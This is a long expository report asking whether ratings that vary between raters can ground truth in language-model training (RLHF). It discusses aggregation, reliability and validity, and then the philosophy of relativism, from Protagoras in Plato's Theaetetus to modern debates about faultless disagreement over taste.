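# Whether ratings that depend on the rater can ground truth in the training of language models

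## What a rating is and what it would mean for it to ground truth

In the training of language models, a rating is a person's recorded judgment of something a model has written, such as that one answer is better than another or that an answer deserves 70 points out of 100. Companies that build language models (programs that produce text by predicting how a text is likely to continue) collect many ratings and use them to change how the models answer. Raters, the people who give these ratings, often disagree, sometimes because one of them has made a mistake but sometimes, it seems, without anyone being mistaken.

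Engineers use "ground truth" to mean the correct value that a label should record. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call the notion nebulous because an item's true value may be unknown or disputed, and there may be no single true value. They also point out that anyone who had the ground truth for every item would not need raters. Teams therefore use raters' verdicts in its place, and many treat the majority verdict as the right answer.

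### From a verdict to a training signal

A language model first learns from a large body of text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the text contains, including harmful material. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training on ratings, comes afterwards. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it in four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one rater judged the same output, an aggregation rule such as majority vote combines their verdicts. Third, developers use the results to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores new outputs in the raters' place, usually with a formula that ties the probability that one output is preferred over another to the difference between their scores. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more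 likely, using the score as the training signal.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of ratings. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was true, but the label records only the preference. The rater may have known who the president was, but someone who knew nothing about South Africa and liked fuller, more careful replies would have left the same label.

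A comparison also gives limited information because it is relative. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. Both answers can be wrong, and the model can still learn from the choice.

Ratings are now only one part of this later training. Lambert also describes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and training on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, as it can with many math problems. Models now supply some of the preference ratings, and Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine ratings in the latest systems. Human ratings still matter most where no program can check the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human ratings remain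 central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

### Two ways a verdict can depend on the rater

An evaluation is rater-relative if different raters can give different verdicts on the same thing. This definition covers two quite different situations.

A rating can depend on the rater in two ways. In the first, the rater affects which verdict is given but not which verdict is correct. A tired rater may miss a misplaced decimal point in a dose that a pharmacist catches, but whether the dose is safe doesn't depend on either of them. In the second, which verdict is correct also depends on the rater. If one reader enjoys a chatty tone and another can't stand it, both can be right about what the tone is like for them.

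There can be a fact about something even when people of different backgrounds judge it differently. Upbringing shapes what people find rude, but it also shapes what they believe about medicines, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists a rater's demographic group, emotional state and experience among the things that can lead to different verdicts, all of them valid, where no agreed truth exists. But a bad mood can also make a rater misread a number, so knowing what caused a verdict does not settle whether it could have been wrong.

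Counting disagreements does not show whether a task has a ground truth either. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on ratings in political science, separates disagreement that comes from unequal competence at a task with a checkable answer from irreducible disagreement tied to who the rater is. It concedes that the boundary between tasks with a single ground truth and tasks without one is poorly defined, and it cites disagreement over medical diagnosis as a sign that ground truth is less stable than people suppose. This is weak evidence, because when doctors disagree about a scan, some may simply be right and the others wrong. One would expect a high rate of disagreement whether raters differ in competence or the task has no single correct answer.

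Raters can also disagree because their instructions are vague, even when they know and value the same things. In an example from Khurana and colleagues, one rater labels "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." a place and another labels it an organization, because the instructions didn't cover city names used for governments. Better instructions would resolve the disagreement without adding to what anyone knows about Berlin.

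### Constitutive and evidential grounding

Verdicts can ground truth in two ways. Grounding is *constitutive* when the verdicts make a claim true, so that nothing beyond them could show it false. Grounding is *evidential* when the verdicts are evidence of a truth that doesn't depend on them, so they can be wrong.

In an election, the valid votes make a candidate the winner, and there is no further fact about who really won that the votes might have missed. An exit poll of the same voters on the same day is only evidence of the result. The voter has the same opinion in the booth and outside it, but the claim and the opinion's role in making it true are different. So the question about a rating is always whether particular verdicts make a particular claim true.

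Coyne makes a related distinction between standards. Some hold regardless of what anyone believes, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose. Others consist in a community's beliefs and values, such as whether an expression is offensive. If offensiveness is a matter of what a community takes offence at, then the community's responses together make it true that an expression is offensive. A rater from that community usually supplies one piece of evidence about those responses, much as an exit poll supplies evidence about a vote.

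Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These scores did not measure the quality of the greeting, and it is hard to see what settled preference they could have constituted. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer given only because the form demands one, with no opinion behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of 44 cases in this class, where each case was a rater scoring an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because the sorting rests partly on their own judgement about which exchanges could give anyone a reason to care, but the greeting is hard to explain any other way.

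### Three rating tasks and the same split

Suppose three raters look at three outputs of a language model. In each case two of them say yes and the third says no.

Suppose a model tells a user how many tablets an adult may take in a day, and two raters judge the dose right while a third judges it wrong. At least one rater is mistaken, and their disagreement has no effect on what the tablets do. The split is modest evidence that the dose is right. If each rater is right four times in five, their errors are independent, and the dose was initially as likely to be right as wrong, the odds that it is right are (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), which is 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A single rater who judged the dose right would have given the same figure, since the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. If the dissenter is a pharmacist, it is sensible to side with her. *Unpacking the Eye of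 the Beholder* describes the standard remedy for tasks of this kind, which is to weight raters by their estimated accuracy and then settle on one label.

*Is the joke offensive?* Here the split itself can be accurate. If the claim is about a community's standard, the community may be divided, so Coyne recommends giving the reward model the share of raters who said yes instead of a single yes or no. But three raters tell us very little about the share of the community that takes offence. Three raters drawn at random would split this way about 24 percent of the time if nine in ten members took offence, and about 22 percent of the time if only a third did. Individual raters can still be wrong, for example by missing that the speaker is using a slur reclaimed by the group it once insulted.

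Khurana and colleagues treat offensiveness as a task with several plausible labels and no single valid one, so two raters can differ without either misjudging the community. On Coyne's account, a rater can get the answer wrong by misjudging what the community holds. Which account is better depends on what "offensive" means in the instructions, and instructions often don't say.

Three raters judge whether the tone of a model's reply is pleasant. The user had written in a panic about a presentation the next day, and the model answered warmly. Two raters find the reply soothing and the third finds it cloying. If each rater is judging whether the tone pleases them, all three can be correct, because each rater's own response makes their verdict true or false. The majority label "pleasant" then discards the fact that the tone is not pleasant to the third rater. It is harder to settle whether "the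 tone is pleasant" expresses one claim whose truth varies from person to person, as truth relativism holds, and that question belongs with disputes about taste.

The data file records "yes, yes, no" for all three. Majority vote turns each into "yes", and a reward model fitted to those labels cannot distinguish a dose that is probably right from a tone that one reader in three dislikes. In practice the judgments are even harder to separate, because raters usually see two complete answers and pick the more helpful one. Coyne observes that helpfulness includes correctness, coherence, complexity and length, and he recommends collecting ratings on separate dimensions. Otherwise, a rater who chooses a warm answer with a slightly wrong dose over a curt one with the right dose records a single preference, which counts in favour of the wrong dose.

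### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if another rater, or the same rater later, would give the same verdict. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, and they can be reliable without being valid.

Suppose three raters check ten answers about doses for children. Five answers give the correct child's dose, and five wrongly give the adult dose. All three raters are using the adult table by mistake, so they mark the five adult doses "right" and the five children's doses "wrong". They agree on all ten answers, and all thirty verdicts are false. When they repeat the task a month later with the same table, they give the same verdicts. Every usual statistic of agreement reaches its maximum. Majority vote would produce ten false labels, and a reward model fitted to them would learn to favour adult doses for children. Adding a hundred raters with the same table would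 only make the result look more reliable.

People who work with ratings know this danger. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on ratings in education, warns that a team can be perfectly reliable while its members share a bias or a misconception. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on the quality of such data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. Most of the researchers calculated agreement and tried to make it high. They acknowledged that high agreement does not imply correctness, but said they often needed it for other people to accept their data as valid. Ten interviews can't establish how common this is, but the motive is plausible because agreement is easy to compute and checking validity requires some other way of knowing the truth.

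When people rate how pleasant a tone is, even the reliability of their ratings should be tested by asking the same person twice, not by measuring agreement between raters. If people's tastes differ, accurate ratings will disagree, and a team that dismissed dissenters to raise its agreement score would make its data less accurate. Someone who likes the warm reply on Monday and again on Friday probably has a taste to report, but the rater of the greeting probably did not. Researchers seldom run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported it.

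Even a steady rater may be measuring the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third who wants something to act on. Each could give the same verdicts month after month, so testing their consistency would not reveal that they were answering different questions. The problem also affects constitutive grounding, where a reader's own response may settle whether a tone pleases her. The training system receives only her click, which is evidence of that response and can be wrong if she clicked carelessly or judged the content when asked about the tone.

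The question is whether a verdict that changes with the rater, and that goes on to shape what the model produces, makes some claim true, indicates that a claim is true, or does neither. The answer depends on which claim is meant, because a rating can be excellent grounds for saying that most readers liked an answer but poor grounds for saying that the answer is correct.

This report examines the question through nine cases. Four are philosophical: Protagoras and Plato on a wind that feels cold to one person and warm to another, disputes about taste, the quarrel between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over what counts as evidence, and the wine tasters in an essay by David Hume. The other five concern how ratings are collected and used: the raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's preferences; combining verdicts from people who want different things; a quiz question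 about the capital of Pennsylvania that most people get wrong; Community Notes, where X users rate corrections to posts; and models trained on approval, including an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

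## Protagoras, Plato and the wind that feels cold to one person and warm to another

Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, wrote that man is the measure of all things. Philosophers often call him the first relativist, mostly because of Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold Fowler, 1921), a dialogue about knowledge. Protagoras' own book, *Truth*, has not survived, and Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, thinks it difficult or even impossible to be sure what Protagoras believed. He is already dead in the dialogue, and Socrates states his views, defends them and then attacks them. From here on, "Protagoras" means Protagoras as Plato presents him, whose views may differ from the real man's.

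### The measure doctrine and the theory behind it

Theaetetus, a young student of mathematics, proposes that knowledge is perception. Socrates answers that Protagoras used to say the same thing in other words. Socrates takes the measure doctrine to mean that things are for me as they appear to me, and for you as they appear to you. His example is a wind that blows on two people, only one of whom feels cold. Protagoras would have us say that the wind is cold for that person and not cold for the other, rather than ask whether it is cold in itself.

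In modern discussions, the wind often feels cold to one person and warm to the other. If one of them had to be wrong about the wind, that person's perception would not be knowledge, because knowledge cannot be false. But if the wind is for each person as it appears to that person, neither is wrong, and the case does not refute Theaetetus' proposal that knowledge is perception.

Erginel writes the doctrine as a formula: a thing has a quality for a person if and only if it appears to that person to have it. The "if" rules out error, since whatever appears to Ann is so for her. The "only if" means that nothing can be so for Ann without appearing to her. If she is deep in a cave and cannot feel the wind outside, the wind is neither hot nor cool for her, because it does not appear to her in any way.

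On this doctrine, Ann's response to the wind is a clear case of constitutive grounding, because it makes the wind cold for her. Most of Protagoras's problems arise because he applies the doctrine to all things.

Socrates offers a theory of why appearance would always match fact, joking that Protagoras must have told it to his pupils in secret. Commentators now call it the Secret Doctrine. According to the theory, nothing is any one thing in itself, and everything comes to be through motion and mixture. When an eye meets a piece of wood, the meeting produces both whiteness and the seeing of it, so the wood becomes white and the eye becomes an eye that sees. When wine meets a healthy tongue, their meeting produces sweetness and a perception of sweetness. When Socrates is ill, the same wine produces bitterness and a perception of bitterness. He can't be wrong about the bitterness because it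 comes into existence along with his tasting it. Each encounter also alters both the perceiver and the thing perceived, so nobody has the same perception twice.

This account is fairly natural for tastes and temperatures, but much less so for judgements such as "torture is never justified" or "Protagoras is wrong". Erginel argues that the theory covers these too, since Socrates states it without restriction and counts the good and the beautiful among the things that come to be in this way. But Erginel admits that the dialogue never explains how the theory would work outside perception, and that the extended version may not be a very compelling account of how people form beliefs.

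### Five readings of the wind

Scholars disagree about what Protagoras means by "cold for Ann". MacFarlane (2024), in *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras*, sorts the possible answers by what Ann and Ben each judge to be the case and whether an accurate judgement is accurate for everybody.

| Reading | What Ann judges | What Ann should think of Ben's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | The wind is cold, full stop | If she is right, he is wrong |
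| Relational properties | The wind is cold-for-Ann | Accurate, because warm-for-Ben is a different property and the wind can have both |
| Private objects | Ann's own momentary wind is cold | Accurate, because he is judging a different wind |
| Moderate relativism | The wind is cold, which is true for her and false for Ben | Accurate, because "the wind is warm" is true for him |
| Radical relativism | The wind is cold, which is true for her and false for Ben | Inaccurate as she assesses it, because "the wind is warm" is false for her |

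The relational-property and private-object readings are both forms of contextualism, the view that the same words express different claims when different people say them. Ann and Ben each make a claim about themselves or their own wind, and both claims are simply true. The two relativist readings are forms of truth relativism, on which Ann and Ben disagree about a single subject. The formal semantics that distinguishes the moderate and radical versions belongs in the discussion of disputes about taste.

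MacFarlane counts Myles Burnyeat and Matthew Evans as moderate relativists about Plato's Protagoras. Under Burnyeat's translation rule, "the wind is cold" is true for Ann if and only if "the wind is cold for Ann" is true absolutely. Mi-Kyoung Lee defends a reading based on relational properties, and Gail Fine defends one based on private objects. MacFarlane knows of nobody who clearly defends the radical reading.

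He rules out objectivism almost at once, because it makes at least one of the two perceivers wrong. The radical reading has a similar defect, because Ann would have to call Ben's perception inaccurate and so could not say that he knows anything by it. Protagoras would then be happy to call other people ignorant, but in the dialogue he is embarrassed to have to do so.

The reading on which each person perceives private objects is harder to dismiss. Fine asks why Socrates should bring in a theory of constant change. If coldness is only a relation, the wind can be cold for Ann and warm for Ben without anything changing, just as six dice are more than four and fewer than twelve. A world of private, fleeting objects would give him a reason to introduce the theory. MacFarlane replies that Protagoras needs the theory to explain why people are *never* wrong about how things are for them, even when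 ill or mad. The theory explains this by having the quality and the perception arise together. MacFarlane also points out that Socrates speaks of the *same* wind, and says that the wine itself, which anyone can drink, becomes bitter. Erginel finds the wind less convincing as evidence, since Socrates may be using everyday language before he has introduced the theory. The wine is better evidence for MacFarlane's side because it comes after the theory.

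Scholars also dispute the meaning of "true for", a phrase Protagoras uses often and which seems to favour a relativist reading. Fine takes "true for Ann" to mean only "true in Ann's opinion", but this reduces the doctrine that whatever a man thinks is true for him to the claim that he thinks what he thinks. MacFarlane, following Lee, has a better explanation. Socrates starts with "cold for" and "sweet for", and introduces "true for" only six pages later, without explaining it. He needs a general term to cover every quality in one sentence. "Whatever appears to Ann is true for Ann" covers the wind being cold for her if it appears cold to her, the wine being sweet for her if it appears sweet, and so on. On this explanation, "for Ann" was already part of each original claim, so the phrase "true for" doesn't make truth itself relative.

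That leaves relational properties and moderate relativism. Moderate relativism has a problem with knowledge. Most philosophers accept that if Ben knows that the wind is warm, then the wind is warm. Ann does not accept that the wind is warm, so she can't accept that Ben knows it is, however accurate she thinks his perception is. Otherwise she would have to say "the wind isn't warm, although Ben knows that it is". Protagoras might have accepted a weaker rule, that whatever Ben knows is true *for Ben*, but MacFarlane finds no passage that shows whether he did.

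He doubts in any case that the dialogue could decide between the two. They agree about when Ann may say "the wind is cold" and when she must take it back. They differ only over which proposition she expresses, and ordinary talk about "what she said" is too loose to settle that. In his example, David says on Monday "It's a beautiful day". On Tuesday Sarah says "Yesterday was a beautiful day" and Manuel says "It's a beautiful day". We might say that Sarah said the same thing as David, because she was talking about the same day, or that Manuel did, because he used the same words. Neither answer is the correct one without a theory of propositions, which the dialogue doesn't contain.

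It matters little for grounding which of the two views Protagoras held. On both, Ann's "cold" is correct because of how the wind appears to her, Ben can't show that it is wrong, and anyone who records the two verdicts without recording who gave them leaves out what would make either one true.

### Does the doctrine refute itself?

Socrates' best-known objection is that Protagoras must agree with the people who say he is wrong. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

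1. Every judgement is true.
2. Some people judge that premise 1 is false.
3. So it is true that premise 1 is false.
4. So premise 1 is false.

The argument is valid, and nobody doubts its second premise. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote some five centuries after Plato, gave the argument in this form. *Relativisme et Théétète 171a-b* (Pitteloud, 2025) translates the passage, in which Sextus credits the argument to both Democritus and Plato and concludes that not every appearance can be true. Sextus himself suspended judgement when appearances conflict. He granted that honey appears sweet, for example, but took no position on whether it really is.

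Aristotle also took Protagoras to mean that every appearance is true without qualification. He argues in book Gamma of the *Metaphysics* that this leads to contradiction, since the same thing would both be so and not be so whenever two people disagreed. To avoid the contradiction, he writes, someone must say only that what appears is so for the person to whom it appears, when it appears and in the way it appears.

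With that qualification in place, the argument changes.

1. Every judgement is true for the person who makes it.
2. Socrates judges that premise 1 is false.
3. So it is true for Socrates that premise 1 is false.

Protagoras can accept the conclusion and still believe premise 1, just as Ann can agree that the wind is warm for Ben and still find it cold herself.

In the lead-up, Plato has Socrates specify for whom an opinion is true, so that it can be true to you and false to the "myriads" who reject it. Socrates also argues that if most people reject the measure doctrine, it is more false than true by as many as the disbelievers outnumber the believers. Few commentators find this argument strong. If truth is always truth for someone, the count gives only the number of people for whom the doctrine is true. Then, at the decisive step, Socrates drops the words "for them" and has Protagoras admit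 that his opponents' opinion is true.

Gregory Vlastos thought the qualification was dropped by oversight. Erginel, like Burnyeat, finds that hard to believe, because Socrates has just stated the doctrine with the qualification, and has insisted on arguing with the mature mathematician Theodorus so that nobody can complain of an easy win over a boy. Fine concludes instead that Protagoras was never a relativist, so there was no qualification to drop. But MacFarlane notes that her Protagoras could escape Socrates' argument just as easily. If Ann's wind and Ben's wind are different winds, then the doctrine Socrates rejects can also differ from the one Protagoras holds.

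Burnyeat's repair keeps the qualification and tries to reach the same conclusion anyway. In Erginel's reconstruction it has four steps.

1. Protagoras believes that a judgement is true for a person if and only if that person makes it.
2. Socrates judges that this doctrine is false, and he means false without qualification.
3. So Protagoras must grant that it is true for Socrates that the doctrine is false.
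4. So Protagoras must grant that the doctrine is false without qualification.

Burnyeat supports the last step by reading "true for Socrates" as "true in the world Socrates lives in". If judging does not make things so in that world, then the doctrine does not hold for Socrates' judgements. Protagoras said it held for everyone's, so he was wrong.

Fine and Michael Wedin object that what is true *in* someone's world need not be true *of* it. If a woman dreams that she is awake, it is true in the dream that she is awake, but not true of the dream. Similarly, it can be true in Socrates' world that some people's judgements are false without that making any judgement false. Protagoras could add that the doctrine is false for Socrates only because Socrates judges it false, as the doctrine would lead us to expect. So the repair doesn't work as it stands. Erginel agrees that Burnyeat moves too quickly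 here, but thinks the conclusion is right.

His own argument is a dilemma in which the measure doctrine must be either true without qualification or true only for the people who believe it.

Suppose Protagoras says that his doctrine, that man is the measure of all things, is true without qualification. Socrates disbelieves it, so according to the doctrine it is false for Socrates. But if a proposition can be true and still be "false for Socrates", then "false for Socrates" seems to mean only that Socrates disbelieves it, and even a firm believer in objective truth could accept that. Protagoras could reply that the doctrine is an exception to itself, so that disbelieving it does not make it false even for Socrates. But then every instance of the doctrine is an exception as well. It would be a plain fact, whatever anyone thought about it, that the wind is cold for Socrates if and only if he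 judges it cold. There would be endlessly many such facts, so man would not be the measure of all things.

If the doctrine is instead true only for its believers, it should have the same standing as its denial, just as "the wind is cold" has the same standing as "the wind is warm". Erginel argues that it can't, because to describe the two as equal, Protagoras has to say that there are many private worlds, and that in some of them people believe there are no private worlds. This description already favours Protagoras' view, since it implies that Socrates misunderstands the kind of world he lives in. Protagoras therefore cannot confine Socrates' denial to a private world while claiming to treat both views alike, and Erginel concludes that he has to accept the denial as simply true.

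The dilemma improves on the repair but does not quite refute Protagoras. If the doctrine is true without qualification, he can no longer claim that all truth is relative. But someone who reads him as Lee does has no reason to mind that "the wind is cold for Ann" is a plain fact, since that was the view from the start. If the doctrine is true only for its believers, Protagoras can say that his talk of private worlds is also true only for him. He then gives nobody else a reason to agree with him, which is a serious fault in a teacher but does not prove him wrong. Erginel allows that Protagoras can keep refusing to admit defeat, but only by dropping out of rational discussion. Pitteloud likewise reads the whole argument as showing that a relativist can't defend the position in a debate, not that the position contradicts itself.

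Pitteloud also observes that only a relativism about everything is open to the charge of self-refutation. Someone who says merely that winds are cold or warm for whoever feels them has made no claim about claims, so the view doesn't apply to itself. Plato seems to see this. Straight after the self-refutation argument, Socrates suggests that the doctrine may be easiest to defend in a narrower form. In that form, what is hot, dry, sweet or anything of that sort is for each person as it appears, but not every woman, child or beast knows what will cure it.

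### Better appearances and tomorrow's fever

The remark about health concerns the weak point in the dialogue's best defence of Protagoras. If everybody is the measure, it is unclear why anyone should pay a doctor, or Protagoras himself. Socrates had already raised this problem rudely by asking about pigs and baboons, and he then answers it speaking as Protagoras.

Plato has Protagoras argue that food is bitter to a sick man and the opposite to a healthy one. The sick man is not ignorant, because the food really is bitter for him, and a doctor who told him otherwise would be talking nonsense. The doctor instead uses drugs to change the man's condition, so that the food becomes pleasant for him and tastes that way. A farmer does the same for sickly plants, and a teacher does it for people with words. Good orators do it for whole cities. Whatever seems right to a city is right for it for as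 long as it thinks so, and a wise orator makes wholesome things seem right in place of harmful ones. Protagoras calls the new appearances better than the old but "in no wise truer".

This is clever because it gives experts a skill without making them better than the rest of us at seeing the truth. Pitteloud objects that nobody could persuade another person to change without standards that both of them share. That seems too strong. The patient can compare the two conditions by his own standards and be glad of the change. He doesn't need to share the doctor's standards to prefer soup that doesn't taste of bile.

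But the patient needs the drug to work, and he has to take it before he knows whether it will. The doctor predicts that if he takes it, his food will taste better tomorrow. The treatment is worth paying for only if some predictions of this kind are right and others wrong, and Socrates bases his last argument on that.

Socrates argues that people may insist that whatever a city decides is just really is just for that city, but hardly anyone would say that whatever it expects to be useful will turn out useful. He then imagines a man with no medical training who thinks he is about to run a fever, and a doctor who thinks the man won't. Socrates asks which of them will turn out to be right. It would be absurd to answer "both", as if the man were going to be feverish for himself but not for the doctor.

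The argument is strong because it works even if we accept nearly everything Protagoras says. Suppose that whether a patient is hot depends entirely on how he feels, and that today he predicts he will be hot tomorrow. If he feels perfectly well tomorrow, then by the measure doctrine he isn't hot for himself, because he is still the measure of his own heat that day. So he was not the measure of tomorrow's heat when he made the prediction. His own later perception shows that the prediction was wrong, so no doctor has to overrule him.

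The patient and the doctor therefore can't both be right, but we need experience of doctors to conclude that the doctor is the one who is right. Aristotle repeats the point in the *Metaphysics*, crediting Plato, and claims only that the two opinions do not carry equal weight on whether a patient will recover. In Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, Socrates concludes that one man is wiser than another and that the wiser man is a measure, while he himself, who knows nothing, is not obliged to be one. David Hume's essay on taste discusses how to recognise people who can serve as a measure.

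Protagoras has one reply left, which draws on the theory of change. Earlier in the dialogue he hints that a person who has changed may no longer be the same person. If so, today's patient and tomorrow's are two people, and nobody has contradicted himself. But the doctor's forecast is then about how things will appear to someone else, and by Protagoras's own doctrine only that other person can judge this. Erginel describes a more stubborn version, in which even what seemed true yesterday depends on how yesterday seems now. A relativist who takes that line can never find himself mistaken, but he can never have been right to hire a doctor either, because no outcome would count for or against the doctor's promise. The claim that the wise bring about better appearances then becomes empty.

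The argument from prediction applies to any claim that later experience could contradict, such as that a patient will have a fever or that a law will make a city richer. The claim need not mention the future. Someone who judges a dose safe is committed to expecting that people who take it will not be poisoned, so the outcome can count against the judgement. The argument also applies to forecasts of pleasure, even though the pleasure is the person's own. If a cook predicts that Ann will find the soup too salty and Ann predicts that she won't, one of them is wrong, and it may well be Ann.

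The argument works only when a judgment can be compared with what happens later, so it does not apply to what Ann reports while she is tasting the soup or standing in the wind. No later event could show that the wind was not cold for her then, even if she comes to like cold winds next year. The argument also does not refute the idea that a city's decision makes something just for that city, unless being just includes doing the city some good later on. Other arguments might succeed in these cases.

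MacFarlane goes further and suggests that Plato agreed with Protagoras about the wind. In other dialogues, Plato keeps the phrase "itself, by itself" for the Forms, his unchanging objects of knowledge, and describes the world of the senses as a place where nothing is just one thing. So Plato, like Protagoras, would not have called the wind cold in itself. On this interpretation, the two agree about what Ann's judgement means, but Plato rejects the further claim that her perceiving the wind amounts to knowledge.

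## Disputes about taste and the modern theory of relative truth

Unlike Protagoras, the philosophers who have revived truth relativism since the early 2000s mostly restrict it to certain kinds of claim, such as claims that a food is tasty or a game is fun. MacFarlane defends a theory of this kind in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). Wright (2016) observes in *Assessment-Sensitivity* that this restriction protects the theory from the old charge that relativism refutes itself.

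Suppose Ann eats a piece of licorice and says "Licorice is tasty". Ben takes a piece from the same bag and says "No, it isn't". They seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and there is a short argument that it cannot happen.

### The proof that somebody is always wrong

In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper presented in London in 2003, Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as a case in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a proof that no such cases exist. The proof, applied to Ann and Ben, runs as follows.

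1. Ann believes that licorice is tasty.
2. Ben believes that licorice is not tasty.
3. Suppose licorice is tasty. Then what Ben believes is not true, so Ben has made a mistake.
4. Suppose licorice is not tasty. Then what Ann believes is not true, so Ann has made a mistake.
5. So either Ann or Ben has made a mistake.

The proof does not depend on the licorice example, so it covers every disagreement. Besides ordinary logic, it needs two assumptions. The first is that licorice is tasty if and only if it is true that licorice is tasty. The second is that believing something untrue is a mistake.

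A realist accepts the conclusion and says that Ann or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a difference we all recognise. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that somebody has miscounted and count again, but nobody looks for a mistake in this way when the disagreement is about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist says that Ann and Ben have both judged as well as anyone could, although one still has a false belief. But if Ben has tasted the licorice, knows everything relevant and has reasoned without error, it is hard to see what could make his belief false.

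Kölbel keeps the logic but gives up the assumption that believing something untrue is always a mistake. Children learn that if someone is right that a room contains 25 chairs, anyone who denies it is wrong. They also learn that they may call chocolate ice cream delicious even if their teacher doesn't. Beliefs about what is delicious still have rules. A child who calls the ice cream delicious but never wants to eat it hasn't understood the word. These rules tie the belief to the believer's own reactions, and since reactions differ, it would be unreasonable to require everyone to agree.

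Kölbel therefore replaces the assumption with a relative one, that believers go wrong if what they believe is untrue in their own perspective, where a perspective assigns a truth value to each proposition. Step 3 now fails. If licorice is tasty in Ann's perspective, it doesn't follow that Ben has made a mistake, because it may not be tasty in his. Ben can still be at fault in other ways, for instance if he has confused licorice with aniseed. For uniformity, Kölbel makes the truth of every proposition relative to a perspective, but he adds that under the rules, people's perspectives can't differ on objective matters. The proof therefore still works for claims about chairs.

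### What Ann and Ben say on each account

Contextualists explain the case without relative truth. They take Ann's sentence to mean roughly that licorice is tasty to her, just as "I am hungry" is about whoever says it. Kölbel lists variants in which the sentence is about the speaker's standard of taste, her group's standard, or that of the experts her society recognises. If each sentence is about its own speaker, Ann and Ben are both right, but they no longer contradict each other. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, compares them to one person saying "I have a headache" and another saying "I do not have a headache".

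Kölbel's second objection is that believing Matisse is better than Picasso is different from believing that one prefers Matisse. Suppose he holds both beliefs on Monday. On Tuesday he studies the paintings, and by Wednesday he thinks the first belief was false and the second true. He could not say this if the two beliefs had the same content. The argument is more persuasive for painting, where study can correct a judgement, than for the taste of licorice.

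In 2005 the linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed that "licorice is tasty" expresses the same claim whoever says it, but that the claim is true or false only relative to a judge. Logicians already evaluated claims at a possible world and a time, since "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Lasersohn added the judge to these two. At the same world and time, "licorice is tasty" is true with Ann as judge and false with Ben as judge. Adding "for Ann" fixes the judge, so "licorice is tasty for Ann" is true whoever the judge is. Without such words, people usually take themselves as the judge.

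This leaves open whose taste decides whether Ann spoke truly. Nonindexical contextualists say it is the speaker's taste when she speaks. MacFarlane distinguishes the context of use, in which someone makes a claim, from the context of assessment, in which someone evaluates it, and says the assessor's taste decides. Moruzzi, in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, states the rule exactly: Ann's acceptance of the claim is accurate, relative to a context of assessment, if and only if the claim is true at the world in which she made it and by the assessor's standard of taste.

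Wright points out that a nonindexical contextualist who listens to Ann and Ben can say that both speak truly. But on MacFarlane's view, a bystander must judge by her own taste, so if she likes licorice, she must say that Ben's claim is false.

Now suppose that Ann, twenty years later, can't stand licorice, and someone reminds her of what she said.

| Account | What Ann and Ben express | Who is right | Ann's old claim after her taste changes |
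|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | Two claims, one about each speaker's taste | Both | It was true, and she need not take it back |
| Nonindexical contextualism | One claim, which Ann accepts and Ben rejects | Both, each by their own taste | It was true, because her taste when she spoke decides |
| Judge parameter | One claim, with a truth value only for a judge | Ann if she is the judge, Ben if he is | False with the older Ann as judge, true with the younger |
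| Assessment sensitivity | One claim, which Ann accepts and Ben rejects | Ann as assessed by someone who likes licorice, Ben as assessed by someone who doesn't | False as she now assesses it, and she must take it back if challenged |
| Simple expressivism | A liking and a dislike, with no claim | Neither is right or wrong | There is no claim to take back |

MacFarlane gives the example of telling his mother as a child that fish sticks were tasty. He now thinks he was wrong and would withdraw the claim. His Retraction Rule requires a speaker to take back an earlier assertion if it is untrue as assessed from her present context. Wright explains that this rule distinguishes MacFarlane's theory from nonindexical contextualism. The two theories allow exactly the same assertions, because at the moment of speaking the speaker and the assessor are the same person with the same taste, but they differ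 over what she should later say about her old claim.

### Experiments on taking claims back

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, tested the fish sticks example in an experiment. In the story, five-year-old John says that fish sticks are delicious, but twenty years later he no longer likes them. His sister then tells him either that what he said was false or that he is required to take it back. Participants rated their agreement with one of these remarks from 1 to 7. A parallel story was about whether building sandcastles is fun. After exclusions, 164 participants remained, roughly 40 for each remark in each story.

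Participants mostly disagreed with the sister. The averages for "false" and "required to take back" were 2.24 and 2.77 for fish sticks, and 2.21 and 2.34 for sandcastles. A relativist could reply that nobody expects people to answer for what they said at five, so Kneer ran a version in which a man's taste for salmon changes within a few weeks. The 87 participants in that version gave averages of 2.41 and 2.51.

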